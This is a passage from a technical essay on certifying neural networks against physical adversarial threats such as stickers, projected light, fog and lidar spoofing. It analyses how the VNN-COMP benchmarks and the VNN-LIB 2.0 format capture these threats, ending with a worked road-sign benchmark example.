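Certificates have since appeared for a practical use of similarity, which is comparing uploads to online platforms with known harmful images. The platforms use perceptual hashes, short codes that should stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. CertPHash trains a special hash network for verification. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies randomized smoothing to the match decision of existing hashes. It also adds a faint optimised pattern to each image before publication, so that later copies are easier to recognise. Across eight hashes, the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%.

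The certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.3. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, this changes each value by a fifth of one brightness level. Sun and colleagues state that the certificate doesn't cover changes such as cropping, rotation or colour shifts, which they test but don't certify. These are the changes an ordinary person would make to get an image past a filter.

### Printed objects

The best-known adversarial object is a 3D-printed turtle that Anish Athalye's group made for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method optimises the surface pattern for the average result over many random viewpoints and lighting conditions rather than for a single picture. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

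No usable certificate exists for adversarial patterns that cover an object's whole surface. Patch certificates come closest, but they assume that most of the object stays visible. A proof for every possible pattern would require the network to recognise the object, such as a turtle, from its outline.

Limiting how far the pattern may differ from a real turtle's shell would make the set smaller. With the camera position and lighting fixed, each pixel is a weighted average of nearby points on the surface, so linear bounds would work well. But a useful certificate has to cover many camera positions at once, and pixel values jump as parts of the object come into view.

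An adversarial object can make a network misread a different object. *SABER* (2025) describes a cylinder with a printed pattern that disrupts the detection of a real vehicle beside it. The paper demonstrates the attack physically but reports no success rate. This case is closer to a patch, since the cylinder fills a limited part of the image, but a certificate would have to cover both the cylinder's shadow and a detector that builds a map of the scene.

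### Projected light

In 2020, Giulio Lovisotto's group used a projector to shine patterns onto stop signs and reported success rates of up to 99% when the surroundings weren't bright. The attacker can switch the pattern off, leaving nothing behind.

In a simple model of projector attacks, the projector can only add light, and a surface reflects the same fraction of that light as of daylight. If the projector adds at most a fraction ρ of the existing light, a pixel with value x can take any value from x to (1 + ρ)x. These ranges form a box that exactly describes the possible images under this model, and ordinary verifiers accept boxes as input.

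Usable bounds are hard to get for light projected onto a sign. If the projector adds 20% to the existing light (ρ = 0.2), a pixel at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, or by about 25 brightness levels, and at dusk ρ may be far above 1. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 40% even when pixel values can change by at most eight levels in either direction. A patch certificate applies if the light covers just a small part of the sign, but a projector can cover the whole sign.

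### Rain, fog and snow

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that researchers use verification mainly for deliberate attacks, and that they use benchmark tests for natural corruptions such as blur from rain and snow.

Even measuring how much rain harms a network is difficult, because nobody can photograph the same moment with and without rain. Maxime Tremblay's group therefore added physically simulated rain to real driving scenes in 2020. Performance fell by about 15% for object detection and 60% for labelling every pixel, and errors in estimated depth grew sixfold.

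Uniform fog is the easiest of the three to write down. It mixes the colour x of each point with the colour A of the fog, depending on the distance z:

x′ = x·e^(−βz) + A(1 − e^(−βz)).

In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres (attenuation coefficient β = 0.03), a dark pixel of value 0.2 on a car 20 metres away becomes 0.47 if the fog's own brightness, A, is 0.8. For a known scene, β is the only unknown, so the possible images form a curve, as they do for a change in contrast, and the methods for contrast should also work for fog. However, verification requires the depth at every pixel, and real fog is patchy and glows around headlights, which a single β does not capture.

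Rain and snow are too complex to describe with a few numbers. Each drop has its own position, size and speed, the road becomes reflective, and water collects on the lens. A formula for all these effects would need thousands of variables and would still leave some out. The learned generators described earlier don't need such a formula, but nobody can prove that they produce every kind of rain.

### Interference with the sensor

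*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists several attacks that use lasers and printed shapes against lidar. In the first of the laser attacks, in 2019, Yulong Cao's group added false points to a car's lidar data to fake an obstacle. About 75% of their attempts succeeded against the driving software they tested.

PointCert, a certified defence from 2023, covers points added to a point cloud. It divides the cloud into separate groups, classifies each group and takes a vote. Each added point can change only one vote, so t added points cannot change the result if the winning class leads by more than 2t votes.

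If an attacker can add 60 points, the winning class needs a lead of more than 120 votes, so the defence needs at least 121 groups even if they all agree. Dividing an object with 1,000 measured points into 121 groups leaves about eight points in each, and a distant car may have fewer than 121 points in total. The certificate also concerns the class of an isolated object, while the attack makes a detector report a new object.

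Most cameras read an image row by row, so a flickering laser leaves bright stripes across it. In 2021, Sebastian Köhler's group used this effect to hide up to 75% of the objects that detectors would otherwise have found. Levine and Feizi's vote over bands, with the bands running horizontally, can certify against one stripe of limited width, but a laser that flickers throughout the exposure can leave stripes in every band.

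### What a clean test proves

For most of these threats, testing is the realistic alternative, and it gives a limited, statistical guarantee. If a network fails on a fraction p of all inputs, the probability that n independent random inputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, 3,000 inputs would all pass with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 3,000 inputs without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the limit after n inputs without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

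The draws must be independent and come from the conditions in which the network will be used. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they show one street in one kind of weather, so they provide little more evidence than a single draw.

This bound gives no protection against someone who searches for failures. Suppose a network fails beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 5σ from a CIFAR-10 image, and every test adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's 3,072 values. The noise has a length of about √3,072·σ, or 55σ, but nearly all of it is parallel to the boundary. It crosses the boundary with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so 3,000 random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failure. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary crosses it every time, with a change about one-eleventh as long as the noise.

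Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its formula covers the worst perturbation within the radius. The defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation, so the attacker can't influence the sampling error.

### Tests with attacks nobody trained for

A tester can also search for failures as an attacker would, but may miss failures that a better search would find. Brown and colleagues expected many defences to pass the three fixed attacks in their warm-up round by overfitting to them, so they allowed any image in the contest itself.

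A more informative test uses kinds of attack that the developers did not train against. ImageNet-UA, a 2023 benchmark, contains eighteen such attacks, including optimised snow and elastic distortions. In a smaller test, Croce and colleagues trained their similarity networks against ℓ∞ changes and then attacked them with ℓ2 changes. The 79.7% in the table above comes from that test. The nearest-prototype classifier did much worse on this kind of test. Its robustness in LPIPS distance carried over only partly to very small ℓ∞ changes and not to larger ones. These results help in choosing between models, but they don't guarantee how a model will perform against a new attack.

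### Conformal guarantees for a perturbation set

Two tools in the 2026 verification competition, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods alongside their proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The basic idea is the one behind conformal prediction, applied to inputs from a single perturbation set. Suppose we run the network on 999 random inputs from the set and the smallest margin is 0.2. Another input drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 are ranked by margin, so the probability that its margin is below 0.2 is at most 1 in 1,000.

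That figure is an average over many possible samples of 999 inputs. To state with 95% confidence that the margin stays above the observed minimum for at least 99.9% of inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 draws, by the same calculation as before. The conformal version gives a number as well as a pass or fail, which is useful for networks that output a distance or a steering angle. It requires no assumptions about the network's structure, so it can be used on networks of any size.

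A conformal guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the distribution that supplied the sample. The choice of that distribution matters as much as the choice of perturbation set. Uniform draws from an ℓ∞ ball almost never land near a particular corner. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that all 3,072 values fall in the worse half of their ranges is 1 in 2³⁰⁷². If the network fails only in that corner, the guarantee is still correct, but an attacker can choose an input there directly.

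## What the benchmarks measure, and what closing the gap would require

VNN-COMP is the main place where verifier developers compare their tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition aims to compare the tools' scalability and speed, so its results are primarily evidence about verifiers and only indirectly about threats.

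### The scoring rule

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives all benchmarks equal weight.

safeNLP alone supplies 1,080 cases, or 30% of the total, but counts no more than cersyve, a set of 12 problems about safe controllers. One solved case is worth about 0.09 points in safeNLP and 8.3 points in cersyve. Penalties can outweigh everything else. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the safeNLP cases and still scored zero on that benchmark, because 86 penalties cost it 12,900 points.

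### Where the input sets come from

The table sorts the benchmarks by where their input sets come from. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30, and the names of four others are clear enough to place them. The last column shows how many cases the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved. The hours are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

| Origin of the input set | Benchmarks | Cases | Time budget (hours) | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
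|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on every pixel (ℓ∞ balls) | 7 | 957 | 36.3 | 752 |
| Pixels chosen in advance, from one to all | 1 | 18 | 6.0 | 18 |
| Patch | 1 | 39 | 3.8 | 39 |
| Camera movement | 1 | 100 | 5.8 | 99 |
| Image generator | 3 | 153 | 27.0 | 152 |
| Text | 1 | 1,080 | 6.0 | 1,080 |
| State of a controlled system | 6 | 428 | 11.1 | 428 |
| Engine sensors, power grids, databases | 3 | 325 | 23.5 | 324 |
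| Artificial problems | 3 | 192 | 10.6 | 191 |
| Mixture of older benchmarks | 1 | 120 | 6.0 | 120 |
| Not described | 3 | 206 | 11.6 | 206 |
| All | 30 | 3,618 | 147.5 | 3,409 |

Seven benchmarks, in the second to sixth rows, cover threats from the earlier sections. They have 1,390 cases in total, 1,080 of them in safeNLP. None covers rotation, rain, snow or a change of population. The benchmark with pixels chosen in advance doesn't cover an ℓ0 ball either, because its designers picked the pixels at random, while an ℓ0 attacker would pick the most damaging ones.

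α,β-CROWN solved 1,388 of these 1,390 cases, compared with 79% of the cases with ℓ∞ balls. Of the 209 cases it failed to solve in the whole competition, 205 are ℓ∞ balls. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that stickers, camera movement and reworded text are nearly solved and that faint pixel changes are the hard part.

The selection of test cases explains some of this. The designers of several ℓ∞ benchmarks removed images that a simple method can already verify, and Challenging Certified Training deliberately includes cases that had timed out before. A case also counts as solved if it ends in a counterexample. Of the 1,388 solved cases, 671 ended in a proof and 717 in a counterexample, with most of the counterexamples in safeNLP.

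### The work done before the verifier starts

The larger reason is that the benchmarks convert the threat into a simple set before verification begins. MetaRoom turns a camera movement into limits on each pixel, dist-shift turns a shear into a ball of latent codes, and safeNLP turns paraphrases into 30-dimensional boxes. CCTSDB-YOLO has only two free inputs, which presumably give the patch's position and are in any case too few to let every pixel of a sticker vary independently.

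The conversion of a threat into a set of inputs determines how much of the threat the set contains and how hard the set is to verify. Halving the range of camera movement, for example, makes every box smaller and raises the share of cases proved, but the score doesn't show that the certificate now covers less. The competition's rules limit a benchmark's running time but don't require its designers to justify the range or check the set against real examples.

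A certificate protects against a real change only if the changed input is inside the specified set and the verifier proves the property for every input in that set. The competition measures only whether verifiers can complete the proof.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Every tool reads its problems in VNN-LIB, a text format for conditions on the inputs and outputs of a network, which is stored in a separate file. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output. It also had no formal grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that one line of mathematics describing a robustness property can become a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

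In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the new version of the format a formal grammar, number types and an exact meaning for every query, and they used the proof assistant Agda to check its consistency. A query can now involve several networks, refer to values in hidden layers and multiply variables. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track were available in the new format, and four in the extended track were available only in that format.

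This makes several of the earlier threats easier to write down directly:

- **Brightness.** For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.5), the condition x₁ − 0.6 = x₂ − 0.5 forces both pixels to change by the same amount. It describes the line of brightened images instead of the box around it. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 could not express such linear relations.
- **ℓ2 balls.** Multiplication makes it possible to limit the sum of the squared changes.
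- **Generators.** A designer can declare the generator and the classifier as two networks and require the output of one to equal the input of the other. Until now, designers had to merge the two files, so the verified file was not the one that runs in deployment.
- **Synonyms.** With whole numbers as inputs, a query can list the allowed tokens at each position. For the earlier 32-word review with 150 billion versions, that takes 96 entries if each word is a single token.

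Other threats are awkward to express in the format. A specification can use multiplication to limit an attack to one changed pixel, by requiring the product of the changes at any two pixels to be zero. This takes 306,936 equations for an MNIST image, and a limit of five pixels would take 3.2 × 10¹⁴. A patch that can appear anywhere can be written as a list of alternatives, one for each position, which version 1.0 also allowed. But the format has no loops, so every condition must be written out, and a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image needs about 2.3 million of them.

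Rotation needs sines and cosines, which the format lacks. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf also needs these functions and includes them in the network file instead. A rotation could go into a helper network in the same way.

Robustness to threats against whole populations still can't be verified. A solver searches for one set of inputs that meets all the conditions, so a query can't express an average over a population. It also can't express the vote in randomized smoothing without writing out every noisy copy of the input.

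### Checking the verifiers

The organisers don't know the right answer for most cases. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. Unless that happens, a reported proof stands.

This rule gives credit to answers that are not proofs. SobolBox searches for failures by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool received credit for 204 of them in the official results. On ViT, a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its ViT result may be a real advance, but the competition's results can't confirm this, because the designers had removed most images with known attacks.

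Two benchmarks therefore include problems built to have known answers. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, so it can detect when a tool wrongly reports a proof. α,β-CROWN found 45 of the hidden counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found seven. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the 60 cases, and α,β-CROWN received one.

The 100 cases in SAT ReLU are built from logical formulas, half of which are known in advance to have a solution. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding the outputs of such neurons counts the false clauses, and two more neurons per variable can detect values other than 0 and 1. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

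However, not every penalty reflects a false proof. Agate, an unfinished tool, received 955 penalties, many because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote to file.

The 2026 competition also checked counterexamples more strictly. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Inputs must now satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a rival's proof.

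A stronger safeguard is to require each tool to output its proof. In the first section's worked example, one half of the split had a margin of 2x₂ − 0.5, with x₂ ≥ 0.3. A counterexample would need 2x₂ ≤ 0.5, but doubling the bound on x₂ gives 2x₂ ≥ 0.6. Together these imply 0.6 ≤ 0.5, which is impossible. The proof is the list of multipliers for the inequalities, here 1 and 2, and a short program can check the arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

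Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used this lemma to independently check proofs from the verifier Marabou. A branch-and-bound proof needs one set of multipliers for each piece of the split, so it can become very long. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, and Roy and colleagues have received a proposal for a standard format.

Even a checked proof usually concerns an idealised network with exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verification of the program code itself, with 912 examples written in C and networks of up to 170,000 parameters. None of these checks covers the conversion from a threat such as camera motion to a box. A proof checker takes the box as given and does not check whether it represents the motion.

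### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Vibecheck placed second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main track and received no penalties. α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, came first with 2,344.0 points, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6.

The verifier combines mostly known techniques, such as bound propagation, integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The result suggests that turning published algorithms into a fast tool no longer takes a team several years. It doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because Bak had already led development of an earlier verifier, nnenum.

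Coding agents are unusually well suited to improving verifiers. Earlier benchmarks are public, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, so an agent can try a change, measure the result and try again. No comparable test exists for a formula meant to describe snow, so somebody has to collect photographs and decide which differences matter.

For threats beyond ℓp balls, the specification is therefore probably a bigger bottleneck than the software. Verification itself is also unfinished. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 cases and Vibecheck solved 33. A more accurate specification usually means a larger set to verify, so better specifications would make the computation harder.

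### Proposals for closing the gap

Cordeiro and colleagues want one specification language that software translates for both training and verification. A team may now train a network for one property and verify a slightly different one, and researchers have found such discrepancies even for simple robustness. Two prototype languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, already let a user define a property once and apply it to every image in a dataset. For the threats covered here, the main benefit would be a short written definition of a rotation or a patch that others can read and reuse.

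An exact specification can still describe the wrong set of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive, so most specifications use small regions around known examples. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) warns that such regions may not contain a single test input, and favours sets defined by patterns of active neurons inside the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express these sets by referring to the network's hidden layers, but a person can't easily tell which real-world changes they include.

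Measuring the gap is the more direct remedy, and earlier sections described two ways to do it. Casadio and colleagues counted how many new sentences fell inside their boxes, and Katz and colleagues searched their generator for the closest match to each training image. Benchmark designers could publish such a number next to the solved rate, using examples they did not use to build the set.

The range of each parameter needs evidence too. For example, the range in MetaRoom is far smaller than that of a robot's real movements. Recordings from working devices would give a better range. A benchmark could then include several ranges, from one that current tools can handle to one that covers the recordings.

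An attack restricted to the certified set shows how much of the missing certified accuracy comes from the network and how much from loose bounds, as Deng and colleagues did for changed pixels. An attack with a real sticker or camera can leave that set, so it tests whether the specification covers the real threat.

Comparable reporting would help readers more than another ranking. Every result should state clean accuracy, certified accuracy on all test images, the share of timeouts and the computing time. Ladner and colleagues report most of this for the six networks from Challenging Certified Training. A single point on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy isn't enough to compare methods, as the study by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos in the first section showed.

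Few papers so far address combined threats. VeriDou and TSS certify some combinations, and Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise to generated images. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes such combinations easier to write, as the following example shows.

### A benchmark entry for tilted road signs

Consider a classifier for German road signs that runs in a car whose camera tilts sideways on uneven roads. Recordings from the car show that 99% of the tilts are at most 6° either way. The figures in this example are invented.

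The designers start with 100 randomly chosen test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The set for each photograph contains every rotation of up to 6° about the centre, with bilinear interpolation and black corners. Each colour value may also differ by half a brightness level (0.00196) to allow for rounding.

**The file.** A helper network turns an angle into a rotated photograph, and a second network classifies it. After a line with the version number, the query begins like this:

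```
(declare-network rotate
  (declare-input angle real [1])
  (declare-output view real [3,32,32]))
(declare-network signs
  (declare-input X real [3,32,32])
  (declare-output Y real [43]))
(assert (and (>= angle[0] -0.1047) (<= angle[0] 0.1047)))
(assert (<= X[0,0,0] (+ view[0,0,0] 0.00196)))
(assert (>= X[0,0,0] (- view[0,0,0] 0.00196)))
```

The first condition limits the angle, in radians. The next two keep the first colour value close to its value in the rotated photograph, and each of the other 3,071 values needs two similar conditions. A final condition requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. If no combination of angle and rounding satisfies all the conditions, the classifier is robust on the whole set.

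Most verifiers have no good way to bound the interpolation inside the helper network. The designers could supply linear bounds from a tool such as Super-DeepG. A mistake in those bounds would invalidate every proof, so the designers should publish the code and test it on thousands of random angles.

**The attack.** Before any verifier runs, the designers try each photograph at 1,201 angles, one every hundredth of a degree.

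Suppose the classifier gets five of the 100 upright photographs wrong. The other 95 become test cases, which at 225 seconds each fit within the competition's six-hour limit. The attack finds a failing angle for 12 of them. A tool finds the same 12 failures, proves 64 photographs robust and times out on the other 19.

The same run then gives several different figures:

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
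| Competition score, if no other tool does better | 100 |
| Share of cases solved | 76 of 95, or 80% |
| Certified accuracy | 64% |
| True share of robust photographs | between 64% and 83% |

Finally, the designers photograph 300 real signs twice, once upright and once with the camera tilted by a known angle. They check whether each tilted photograph lies inside the set built from the upright one. Almost none will, because sensor noise often changes a pixel value by more than half a level. An allowance of 2/255 would cover more of them. But at that ℓ∞ radius, CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification reach only about 66% certified accuracy without any rotation. Certified accuracy on the signs would therefore probably fall well below 64%.

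The designers would have to publish this lower figure, or admit that the higher one covers only image files that have been rotated, not images taken by a tilted camera. Either would be more useful to the car's manufacturer than a score of 100.

### Objections

Such benchmarks take more work to create than a set of ℓ∞ balls, which anyone can produce from a public dataset in minutes. Photographing 300 signs twice would take a few days, which seems reasonable for a benchmark that researchers may use for years, but photographing them in rain or snow would take far longer. The competition is already expensive to run, since it would have needed about 1,900 hours of rented computing if all 13 tools had used the full time on every benchmark. The organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own machines.

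Teams can also overfit to any fixed benchmark. They tune their tools to each one, a practice Ladner and colleagues want to reduce. In 2025, participants had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test cases. ReluSplitter, the benchmark built from older ones, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. This keeps old problems difficult without making them more realistic. Designers could also overfit to a measured gap by widening a set just enough to include the published photographs. Keeping some photographs secret would make that harder.

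The people who build the tools also have a large influence on which benchmarks are used. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in that track. The team did not win all seven, so there is no sign of unfairness, but participants have little reason to vote for a benchmark whose threat their tools can't read.

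A good argument for keeping the ℓ∞ benchmarks is that better verifiers for boxes help with every threat, because nearly every conversion ends in a box or a small ball. The history of patches and few-pixel attacks supports this argument, but it doesn't justify treating a score on converted problems as evidence about the original threat. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) similarly warns that a certificate for a badly modelled problem can still leave a network unreliable.

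Realistic ranges may also be too specific to share. A tilt of 6° suits one car and one camera. Another manufacturer would need different numbers, but could reuse the road-sign entry's helper network, its attack and its way of measuring the gap. The consequences of an error are similarly specific, because they depend on the system around the network. VNN-COMP checks properties of a network on its own. Sasaki and colleagues describe a category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, that complements it by testing how whole systems behave when a network controls them.
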